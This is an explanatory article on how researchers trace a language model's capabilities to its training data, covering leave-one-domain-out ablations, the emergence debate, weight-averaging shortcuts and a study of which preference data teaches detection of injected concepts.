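# Leave-one-domain-out experiments and training-data attribution: finding which data gives a language model a capability

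## What it means to say that a capability came from certain data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the network on a very large collection of documents, rather than programming its abilities by hand. A model that can answer questions in Persian or find a bug in a program learned to do so from data, but for most abilities nobody can readily say which data.

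Knowing which data a capability came from helps a company decide what text to collect to make a model better at mathematics, or what text to remove so that the model does not help build a biological weapon. Data filtering, the removal of unwanted material before training, prevents a dangerous capability only if that capability depends on the material the filter removes.

In this field, a capability is something a model can do, as measured by a stated test. For example, a model might give the exact answer to 80 per cent of a fixed set of three-digit additions. Researchers can measure whether that percentage changes when the training data changes, whereas "good at arithmetic" is too vague to trace to any data.

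### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The loss measures the remaining error and falls as training goes on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published all the data and code as well as the finished weights. Pretraining for these models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other text. Two shorter stages of the same kind followed, one using data rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other using data rich in long documents.

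A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict good replies to example requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Previously, developers trained a separate model to score answers, then applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) against those scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip both steps and learn from the pairs directly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this procedure as much like supervised learning. Many developers, including Olmo 3's, still add a round of reinforcement learning at the end.

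Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a related model with 7 billion parameters, lists about 2.15 million SFT examples (3.4 billion tokens) for the version that answers without lengthy reasoning, and about 260,000 DPO pairs. The SFT set is less than a thousandth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text. An ability seen in the finished assistant may come from any of these stages, so a claim about its origin has to name the stage.

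### What counts as a domain

Researchers usually ask about domains rather than single documents, because there are too many documents. A domain is a labelled part of the training data, such as code, mathematics or multilingual text, and someone has to choose the labels. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) distinguishes splits by web origin (everything from GitHub), by type of content (everything that is code) and by statistical similarity, where an algorithm groups documents that resemble one another. The Olmo 3 developers used an automatic classifier to sort their web text into 24 topics, then divided each topic into 20 quality bands, making 480 parts. *LinMix* combined each of 24 topics with each of 24 formats, such as news or academic writing, and kept the 288 largest combinations.

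None of these divisions is the natural one, and documents in one domain can teach skills associated with another. A page of recipes labelled as food may teach a model to double quantities and convert units, and it stays in the training set when a researcher removes "mathematics". Any finding about a domain therefore depends on how the documents were labelled.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Many of the capabilities people most want to trace are called "emergent", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

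In its better-known sense, "emergent" describes an ability that appears abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collects dozens of cases. On a test of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. Other writers also use the word for jumps within one training run.

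The other meaning is that nobody trained for the ability directly. Wei and colleagues also mention that pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks in question. The two meanings don't always apply together, since a model may improve gradually at something its developers never aimed at, or suddenly at something its training data is full of. The puzzle about data comes from the second meaning, because an ability that no one set out to teach has no obvious source. The first meaning, sudden improvement, affects how to measure the ability, and it led to a long debate.

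### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, so that the probability of getting one token right is

$$p = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0,$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now let the test give a point only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If errors are roughly independent, accuracy is about $p^{L}$. With a five-token answer, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 3 per cent. At 70 per cent per token it scores 17, at 90 per cent it scores 59, and at 98 per cent it scores 90. The underlying skill climbed steadily while the score sat near the floor and then shot up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general form: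 take any score that changes smoothly, record only whether it exceeds a threshold, and the result can leap from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size rather than jumping. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, the small models scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and found that more than 92 per cent of the claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

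Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, and later evidence supported them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text. Performance rose from the start on eight of twelve tests. On the other four, which were examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. For the two examination sets, the threshold also appeared in a smooth measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities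 by Finetuning*, also found jumps under a smooth measure on two standard benchmarks. They added that in many practical settings the measure people care about is itself all-or-nothing.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the correct next token during individual training runs of small open models called Pythia. The probability stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The point at which it jumped varied with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had already found variation between seeds when comparing finished models. The Pythia models had at most 410 million parameters and did elementary tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, so the result may not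 carry over to harder abilities in large models.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not others, since sharp transitions also appear in smooth measures and in models' internal workings. They consider it an open question which jumps reflect a real change of mechanism.

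The same arithmetic applies to any experiment that removes data. Suppose that removing a domain lowers the chance of getting each token right from 95 to 80 per cent. Exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers then falls from about 60 to 11 per cent, and a researcher with no other score may well report that the capability is gone.

### The counterfactual question

Saying that a capability came from certain data is a counterfactual claim about how the model would differ if it had been trained without that data. Usually, no such model exists. To test the claim, we also have to specify what, if anything, replaces the removed data. Removing a tenth of the training text changes both its content and its amount unless other text is added, and different replacements can give different answers.

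People often confuse this question with the weaker, much easier question of which training text resembles the output. OLMoTrace, a search tool that Barez and colleagues describe, finds the longest passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training data. *Generalization vs. Memorization* compares short word sequences in a model's tasks with those in its pretraining text. Such methods are well suited to detecting when a model recites its training text.

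How closely a training document resembles a model's output doesn't always show how much it affected that output. If a sentence appears in the training data a thousand times, a search will find every copy, but deleting any one of them would probably change nothing. A document can also matter without sharing a phrase with the output. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to translate a short text about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. A method that estimates influence picked out a training document about an entertainer's career, which doesn't mention dogs or frisbee but alternates between English and Chinese sentences. Such a text could help a model learn to translate, but a search for matching words would not have found it.

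### Three ways to answer it, and what they cost

The direct way to test whether a capability came from certain data is to train again without the data and compare the two models. Researchers call this data ablation, or a leave-one-domain-out experiment if they remove one whole domain and keep the rest. It answers the counterfactual question as asked, but almost nobody can afford it at full scale. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 top-end graphics processors (GPUs). Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole 56-day project, including post-training, cost 2.75 million dollars. Repeating it once for each of their 24 web topics would cost about 66 million. Researchers therefore experiment on smaller models. Baniecki and colleagues trained hundreds of models with only 30 to 100 million parameters on different mixtures and used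 them to predict what a larger one would do. Researchers can also save money by removing domains from the post-training data only. A DPO run on the same Olmo 3 model used 64 GPUs for at most 18 hours, which would cost roughly 2,300 dollars at the same hourly price.

Single-domain training is the reverse experiment, in which researchers train on one domain alone and see whether the capability appears. This takes little compute when they start from an existing model, because the added data can be small. The Olmo 3 developers screened datasets in a similar way, but mixed the candidate data with ordinary web text. They continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of each, then compared the result with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text only. Each such test uses less than a five-hundredth of the tokens of full pretraining. However, the starting model has already learned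 a great deal. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task brings out the ability in models too weak to show it when given a few examples in the prompt. A little data can therefore complete a capability that pretraining had mostly built, so a success shows what the domain adds to that starting model, but not that the domain could teach the capability from scratch.

Researchers can also estimate the effect from gradients, without retraining. A gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Methods such as influence functions combine the gradient for a training document with the gradient for a test answer to estimate how the answer would shift if that document had counted slightly more or less in training. Researchers can use one trained model to estimate the effects of any number of documents. The computation is still heavy. The exact formula needs a matrix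 with one row and one column for every weight, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so practical methods approximate it. These methods estimate the effect of a small change in how much a document counts, so using them to predict the effect of removing one document, or a million, is an extrapolation.

### Necessary and sufficient domains

Leaving a domain out of training tests whether it is necessary for a capability, while training on that domain alone tests whether it is sufficient. If a commuter can reach the office by bus or by tram, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the commuter can take the other. If both lines cross the same bridge, the bridge is necessary but not sufficient, because the commuter still needs a bus or a tram.

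A domain is necessary for a capability if a model trained without it lacks the capability, under a stated rule for what data replaces it. A domain is sufficient if training on it alone produces the capability from a stated starting model. Both definitions also need a stated test and pass mark to determine whether a model has the capability. The starting model matters because a domain may be sufficient for one model but not another, and a model that already nearly has the capability will pass the test whichever domain it is trained on.

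A domain can be sufficient for a capability without being necessary when other data teaches the same thing. In 2026, researchers working with Olmo 3 models reported an extreme case in which every domain they tested was sufficient for a capability and none was necessary.

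## How a leave-one-domain-out experiment is run

To test whether a domain is necessary, researchers must decide how to label the data and what to train on in place of the data they remove. Either decision can reverse the result, and published experiments differ on both.

### The procedure

Researchers divide the training data into domains, using a rule that assigns each document to exactly one of them. They fix a training budget, usually a number of tokens, and train a reference model on the full mixture. Then, for each domain they want to study, they train another model from the same starting point and with the same settings, but without that domain's documents. They evaluate every model on the same tests. Studying seven domains takes eight training runs, or 24 with three seeds per run.

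The effect of a domain $d$ on a test is the score of the full model minus the score of the model trained without that domain:

$$\Delta_d = S(D) - S(D \setminus d)$$

Here $D$ is the full training data, $D \setminus d$ is the data without domain $d$, and $S$ is the test score of a model trained on the given data. If the full model scores 60 and the model trained without books scores 57, the effect of books is 3 points. A negative effect means the model did better without the domain. When the measure is a loss, where lower is better, researchers swap the two terms so that a positive number still means the domain helped.

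A domain can have a positive effect without being necessary. In this example, books are necessary only if the pass mark is above 57 and no higher than 60. Most of the studies below set no pass mark, so they show how much a domain contributes rather than whether the capability depends on it.

### What fills the gap

The formula doesn't specify whether anything replaces the removed documents. Suppose a corpus holds 70 billion tokens of web text, 20 billion of code and 10 billion of mathematics. Suppose also, unrealistically, that each billion tokens adds a fixed amount to the score on a mathematics test: 0.2 points for web text, 0.3 for code and 2 for mathematics. The full model then scores 14 + 6 + 20 = 40. Removing the code gives three different results, depending on what, if anything, replaces it.

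| What replaces the code | Web text (billion tokens) | Mathematics (billion tokens) | Score | Effect of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 10 | 34 | +6 |
| Web pages drawn at random | 90 | 10 | 38 | +2 |
| More web text and mathematics, in proportion | 87.5 | 12.5 | 42.5 | −2.5 |

Code is worth the same in every row, but the experiment compares it with something different each time. In this toy model the effect is

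$$\Delta_d = n_d\,(v_d - v_f)$$

where $n_d$ is the amount of text removed, $v_d$ is its value per billion tokens, and $v_f$ is the average value of the text that replaces it. That average is 0 for an empty gap and 0.2 for web pages. For the proportional mixture it is 0.425, because an eighth of the added text is mathematics. Real scores don't add up so neatly, but a real experiment also measures how useful a domain is compared with its replacement.

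Removing the code without replacing it also shortens training, by a fifth in the toy example. To separate the effect of shorter training from the effect of losing code, a researcher can train a control model on the full mixture with the same number of tokens deleted at random. The control scores 32, which is 2 points below the model without code.

Replacing the removed domain with random text keeps the amount of training constant and lets the researcher compare the domain with generic material. The outcome depends on where the random text comes from. If the researcher removed code, for instance, replacement text from ordinary web pages may bring some back, because those pages contain some code.

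Upsampling, which means taking more text from every remaining domain, keeps the training budget and the balance between those domains the same. However, it also adds text from whichever of them matters most for the test. If the full run already used every document, upsampling repeats some of them, and a model usually learns less from a second pass over the same text than from the first.

### Does training on code improve reasoning?

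For several years, researchers reported that training on code improves a model's general reasoning. Ma and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, found that pretraining on mixed code and text improved logical, scientific, analogical and legal reasoning, with little sign of harm elsewhere. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, got the best overall results when code made up about a quarter of the data, but scores on knowledge tests fell severely when it made up more than three quarters.

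Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven domains: web text, pure code, mixed code and language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books, and multilingual text. They trained one model on the full mixture, one without pure code and one without mathematics. When they removed a domain, they kept the total number of training tokens the same by adding data from the remaining domains in proportion to their size.

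The corpus contains 10 trillion tokens. Training took 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, so covering the whole corpus once would have required sequences of about 200,000 tokens, far longer than is usual in pretraining. The models therefore probably trained on only a small part of the corpus, and upsampling could draw largely on new documents instead of repeats.

Removing pure code lowered programming scores, as expected, but raised mathematics scores. Averaged over the mathematical tests, the model trained with code scored about 14 per cent lower than the model trained without it. The two were almost level on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but the model with code scored 23 per cent lower on the harder competition problems of the MATH test. These are relative differences, not percentage points. Including mathematics data raised scores on competitive programming problems from Codeforces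 by 37 per cent, but lowered scores by 17 per cent on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a short program will do.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with earlier work to how they defined code. Their pure-code domain holds standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, with comments and explanations stripped out. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and fragments of web-page markup in a mixed domain, which they kept in the training data when they removed the pure-code domain. Aryabumi and colleagues had counted Markdown, HTML and CSS as code, although such files often contain a lot of ordinary prose.

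A notebook might solve an interest-rate problem with a paragraph of explanation, two formulas and ten lines of Python. Under a broad definition, the notebook counts as code, so removing code also removes a worked solution. Under the narrow definition, it stays in the training data. If worked solutions are what teach reasoning, an experiment that uses the broad definition will find that code improves reasoning, while one that uses the narrow definition won't.

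The explanation is plausible, but Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed only pure code and mathematics, never the mixed domain, so they did not show that the mixed documents provide the benefit. Their supporting evidence comes from a different comparison, for which they trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text and used it to pick out mathematics documents with a similarly orderly layout, such as solutions set out in explicit steps. They then replaced other mathematics text with these documents, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average mathematics scores rose by about 18 per cent and MATH scores by 23 per cent, while GSM8K scores fell by 6 per cent. This suggests that step-by-step solutions help with hard problems, but it does not show how much mixed code and language contributes.

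The rule for filling the gap matters here too. Removing pure code increased the share of every other domain, including mathematics. Zhao, Fang and colleagues describe their results as the effects of substitution under a fixed budget, and they note that giving more of that budget to code leaves less for mathematics. So pure code was less useful for these tests than the text that replaced it. Code could still improve mathematics a little, as in the last row of the toy example.

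The paper also reports the comparison on four smaller models, where the effects were smaller. Removing code raised their overall mathematics scores by between 1.3 and 5 percentage points, and the MATH score rose in all four. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the main model had done 47 per cent worse with code, but all four smaller models did better with it. The paper gives one score for each configuration and no measure of variation between repeated runs. The evidence that pure code does not generally improve reasoning is therefore fairly consistent, but the size of the harm to mathematics is uncertain.

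### Leaving out datasets in a small model

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran leave-one-out experiments to choose training data for models small enough to run on a phone. They trained models from scratch on seven pretraining datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. They drew equally from each dataset, whatever its size, and repeated no document. The team then measured loss on three collections of sample text, covering code, mathematics and general knowledge, instead of scoring test answers.

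Removing FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, did the most harm in all three areas. The team suggests that its breadth connects the other domains. Another possible reason is that the measure favoured text resembling FineWeb-Edu, because the team chose the sample text partly with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates how educational a page is.

StarCoder, a dataset of program code, helped with mathematics as well as code. This differs from the result on the 10-trillion-token corpus but does not contradict it, because that experiment tested how well models solved problems, while this one measured how well they predicted mathematical text. Some of that text came from Algebraic Stack, which consists largely of mathematical program code, so a model trained on StarCoder would predict it better.

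The team published these pretraining results only as curves. They gave exact scores for a second experiment, which used supervised fine-tuning. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned their 950-million-parameter model on every combination of three datasets of worked solutions, in mathematics, science and code, so the table contains both leave-one-out and single-dataset runs. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU is a multiple-choice examination covering many subjects.

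| Fine-tuning data | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 57.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 | 43.7 |
| Without mathematics | 29.4 | 65.3 | 14.3 | 44.4 |
| Without science | 58.4 | 65.6 | 10.9 | 40.4 |
| Without code | 60.0 | 66.9 | 0.6 | 45.0 |
| Mathematics only | 57.4 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Science only | 23.8 | 62.2 | 3.4 | 45.6 |
| Code only | 16.2 | 31.0 | 12.0 | 39.9 |

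By the formula above, the effect of the mathematics data is 28.4 points on MATH but only 3.2 on GSM8K. The effect of the code data is 13.1 points on LiveCodeBench and −2.2 on MATH. Even within one experiment, the measured effect of the mathematics data on mathematical ability therefore depends on the benchmark.

Suppose the pass mark on GSM8K is 60. Mathematics data alone is then sufficient, and so is science data alone. No dataset is necessary, because the model still passes when any one of them is left out. Much of this is due to the pretrained model, which already scored 61.6 on GSM8K before any fine-tuning when the prompt included eight worked examples. Its last stage of pretraining had included GSM8K's own practice questions. The science data may have done little more than keep an existing ability usable.

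Raising the pass mark slightly, to 66, makes the science data appear necessary, because the model trained without it scores 65.6. But the model trained on mathematics alone, also without science data, passes with 68.2. Either the code data lowered the score somewhat or the difference is due to chance. In both cases, missing the pass mark by 0.4 points is too small a gap to settle whether a dataset is necessary.

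The three datasets also differ in size, from about 0.8 million examples for science to 3.2 million for mathematics. The paper does not describe replacing the removed examples, so the models trained on fewer datasets presumably had less training data.

### Leaving out kinds of task

The same design works when the training data does not exist in advance. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that the models generated themselves. One copy of a model writes tasks based on Wikipedia articles, a second copy learns to answer them by searching for information, and a third, which never changes, grades the answers. The tasks ask for long answers to questions, summaries, plans or pieces of writing. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the researchers removed one of these four kinds of task at a time and kept all other settings the same.

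Training on all four kinds of task raised the average score on eight tests from 37.7 to 43.1. Leaving out long question-answering lowered the average to 40.0, and leaving out any one of the other three lowered it to between 41.2 and 41.5. Every reduced mixture still beat the starting model, so no single kind of task was necessary for improvement. The four drops add up to about 8 points, more than the 5.4 points gained from training on all four kinds, so they cannot be treated as separate shares of the improvement.

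The effects on some tests are larger than the averages. Removing the writing tasks lowered the creative writing score from 28.4 to 20.3, below the starting model's 24.9. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, removing any of the four kinds raised the score. All four kinds may interfere with medical advice, but a simpler explanation would be that the full run happened to score low on HealthBench. Every effect is measured against that same run, so a low score there would make all four removals look beneficial.

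The effects also depended on when the researchers measured them. The full mixture led the best reduced mixture by 0.24 points after the first of three rounds of training and by 1.55 points after the third. If the researchers had stopped early, leaving out one kind of task would have seemed to hardly matter.

### Replacing individual documents

Removing a whole domain changes many things besides the material that a researcher suspects of teaching a capability. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a more precise procedure that uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They applied it to the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

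Researchers first choose test questions that the model starts to answer correctly at a certain checkpoint and keeps answering correctly afterwards. They then search the training data from just before that checkpoint for documents related to those questions. They replace these documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training, then retrain the model through the altered stretch, starting from the checkpoint at its beginning. Everything else stays the same, including the order of the remaining documents.

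One study tested a language model on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The researchers first replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which made up 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of all documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It fell to that baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44 per cent of all documents. Documents that mention both halves therefore help a model learn a fact, but it can also learn the fact from other documents.

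A second study used multiple-choice questions. The researchers searched for documents related to each question and replaced about 1,000 of them per question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8 to 48.3 per cent when they searched by shared words, but only to 59.4 per cent when they used a neural network that compares meanings. On MMLU, searching by shared words lowered the same model's accuracy from 89.8 to 76.0 per cent. How much the data seems to matter therefore depends on how good the search is.

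Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated the original training unchanged. They had chosen questions that the original run answered correctly, so a perfect repetition would have scored 100 per cent. The repeated runs averaged between 78 and 90 per cent on the multiple-choice sets. The researchers attribute the differences to small irregularities that arise when many processors share the work. If they had compared the altered runs with the original instead of with these repetitions, they would have mistaken 10 to 22 points of chance variation for an effect of the data.

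Each altered stretch covered only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, all early in pretraining. Earlier documents had already affected the model, and it might have learned the same facts from later ones anyway. The experiment can therefore show which documents led a model to learn something at a particular moment, but not that the finished model would lack the knowledge without them.

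### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Researchers can also compare existing models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and fitted a statistical model to predict test scores from size, architecture and data composition. The best compromise between language and programming tests appeared at about 15 to 25 per cent code in the training data, close to the share that Aryabumi and colleagues recommended.

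This method requires no pretraining, but it finds associations that may not be causal. Developers who use more code may also filter their data better or choose different architectures, and the statistical model can adjust only for differences that someone recorded. Liu and colleagues also had to use the broad labels that developers publish, so their analysis cannot separate pure code from code mixed with explanations.

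Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, found a way to reuse training runs. With $n$ parts of a corpus there are $2^n$ possible combinations, so training a model on each soon becomes impossible. They trained one model on each part instead and simulated a combination by averaging the models' weights. To estimate the result of leaving out part $d$ when all parts are the same size, a researcher would calculate

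$$\theta_{-d} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq d}\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the weights of the model trained on part $j$. The calculation takes the first weight from each model and averages them, then does the same for the second, and so on.

Averaging the weights of unrelated models would produce nonsense, so Na and colleagues began with a single model they had trained on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books. They made copies and trained each for another billion tokens on one part of a collection of academic papers or Wikipedia articles. To check the estimates from averaging, they also trained real models on the combined data for a sample of combinations. They then compared the averaged and real models' perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, on text from other sources. The correlation between the two sets of perplexities was between 0.95 and 0.99 in the basic experiments.

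The savings grow with the number of combinations. The academic papers fell into 22 fields, which make 231 possible pairs. Na and colleagues estimate that evaluating every pair by averaging would take 640 GPU-hours, compared with 2,688 for training a model on each. Averages of 130-million-parameter models also predicted which pairs would work best for 1.1-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.93.

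Parts of unequal size cause difficulties because the best way to weight them varies with the data. For pairs of academic fields, the best method was to split each field into equal units, average the units within each field, and then average the two fields. This gave a correlation of 0.98, against 0.85 for averaging all the units at once. For pairs that combined an academic field with a Wikipedia topic, averaging all the units at once was better, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.81 for averaging within each source first. A researcher who picks the wrong weighting would get a poor estimate, and would need some real training runs to find out.

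The method also fails to establish much of what a leave-one-domain-out experiment is meant to establish. Every copy has already learned from the same 42 billion tokens, so averaging cannot show whether a domain is necessary when training from scratch. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can solve a problem. A high correlation shows that the estimates rank the combinations roughly correctly, but not that they give the right size of effect. Na and colleagues also only compared combinations with the same number of parts, such as pairs with other pairs. Their evidence therefore supports ranking domains by how much each one's absence hurts, since every leave-one-out average has $n-1$ parts. They did not test comparing such an average with the full set of $n$ parts, which the formula for a domain's effect requires.

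## An experiment in which every domain was reported sufficient and none necessary

Post-training takes little enough compute that researchers can test every domain both by leaving it out and by training on it alone. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with eight domains of preference data in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They were looking for the data that gives a model the ability to notice that a researcher has added a concept to its internal activity.

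### Detecting an injected concept

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds several thousand numbers for every token, which the next layer uses and modifies. To inject the concept "bread", Macar and colleagues record the numbers at one layer while the model processes "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. The difference is a pattern associated with bread. They multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the model's numbers at the same layer during a conversation unrelated to bread.

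Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test in 2025. The researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of the trials that contained one, with almost no false alarms.

Naming the concept is less remarkable than it sounds, because adding a pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Reporting an injection requires the model to answer yes when there is one and no when there isn't. Macar and colleagues therefore concentrate on detection, and measure it by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

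$$\text{detection score} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{injection}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no injection})$$

A model that always answers yes scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that always answers no. The subtraction matters in practice because the pretrained version of Google's Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without one.

A second measure, the naming rate, is the percentage of injection trials in which the model both reports an injection and names the right concept. Another language model grades the replies for both measures.

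Researchers disagree about whether passing this test counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which repeated the test on open models, found that results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after several controls. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate but asks whether the model represents its own state or merely reacts to an irregularity and then reports it. The training experiments don't depend on the answer, since they only need a capability with a stated test.

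### Finding the training stage

Macar and colleagues first looked for the training stage at which the capability appears. They used OLMo-3.1-32B, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, because its developers publish a copy from each stage. The pretrained copy and the copy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave many false alarms. The SFT copy had a detection score of −11.5 percentage points, meaning it reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one. The copy after DPO was the first with almost no false alarms and a moderate detection rate, scoring +9.8 points.

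The team then repeated the DPO stage on a small scale. They started from the SFT copy and drew 5,000 preference pairs at random from Dolci, a public dataset used to train the OLMo models. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, puts the whole dataset at about 260,000 pairs, so the sample was roughly 2 per cent of it. They trained for one epoch, or one pass through the pairs, in batches of eight, for a total of 625 updates. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

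This short run raised the detection score from −11.5 to +14.4, above the official DPO copy's, and the naming rate from 1.7 to 7.0 per cent. Dolci is a general-purpose dataset for making a better assistant, so the capability is emergent in the sense that nobody trained for it directly. Goodfire found another unplanned effect of DPO on Dolci, which improved models' general performance but made them less robust to certain harmful requests.

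### Eight domains, removed and alone

To find out which of the preference data mattered, Macar and colleagues sorted the pairs into eight domains by the label on each prompt. For each domain, they trained one model on all the other domains and one on that domain alone, always starting from the SFT copy. Below, "language tasks" means standard exercises in natural-language processing, and "general" means pairs with no narrower label.

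| Domain | Detection score without it | Naming rate without it (%) | Detection score, this domain only | Naming rate, this domain only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +11.5 | 7.0 | +3.8 | 6.0 |
| Language tasks | +11.1 | 5.6 | +6.5 | 5.2 |
| Instruction following | +11.6 | 5.8 | +10.5 | 6.8 |
| General | +13.1 | 5.4 | +11.9 | 6.4 |
| Code | +14.2 | 6.8 | +8.3 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics | +12.7 | 6.0 | +7.8 | 1.6 |
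| Science | +11.9 | 5.8 | +8.7 | 5.4 |
| Multilingual | +8.3 | 5.4 | +14.9 | 6.0 |

Training on all domains gave +14.4 and 7.0 per cent. The detection score ranged from +8.3 to +14.2 with one domain removed, and from +3.8 to +14.9 with only one domain. Removing multilingual data did the most damage, and it was the only domain that matched the full mixture by itself. The paper gives margins of about 2 points for most of these scores, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

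The paper doesn't give the number of pairs in each domain run. If the team filtered the original 5,000 pairs, an average domain would have had only 625, enough for about 78 updates. The learning rate rises gradually over the first 50 updates, so such a run would have ended soon after reaching the full rate. If the team instead drew 5,000 new pairs from each domain, all the runs were the same length and the scores are directly comparable. Without the number of pairs, a low score for safety data could mean that safety data teaches detection poorly, or only that there was little of it.

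Macar and colleagues describe the results in two conflicting ways. They write in the main text of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and in their summary of it on the forum LessWrong, that every domain is sufficient and none is necessary, but they write in the table's caption that no single domain is "necessary or sufficient".

A stated pass mark would resolve the disagreement between the main text and the caption. Suppose a model has the capability if its detection score is at least 3 points. Every single-domain model then passes, as does every model with one domain missing, so the main text is right. The caption would be right only if the pass mark were both above 14.9, so that no domain passes alone, and no higher than 8.3, so that every model with one domain missing still passes, which is impossible. The caption makes sense only if it applies two different standards, with "sufficient"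 meaning as good as the full mixture and "necessary" meaning that removing the domain destroys the capability.

A stricter pass mark changes the main text's conclusion too. At +9.8, the score of the official DPO copy, only instruction following, general and multilingual data are each sufficient, and multilingual data becomes necessary because the model trained without it reaches only +8.3. The finding that every domain is sufficient and none necessary therefore holds for a low pass mark, which requires a model to tell whether an injection is present a little better than chance.

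### Mathematics alone and the second measure

DPO on mathematics alone raised the detection score to +7.8 but left the naming rate at 1.6 per cent, practically the same as the 1.7 per cent before DPO. Since the detection score is the detection rate minus false alarms, this model must have reported an injection in at least 7.8 per cent of the injection trials. It named the right concept in at most about a fifth of the trials in which it reported an injection. By the naming rate, mathematics isn't sufficient, and code, at 3.4 per cent, provided only part of the usual gain.

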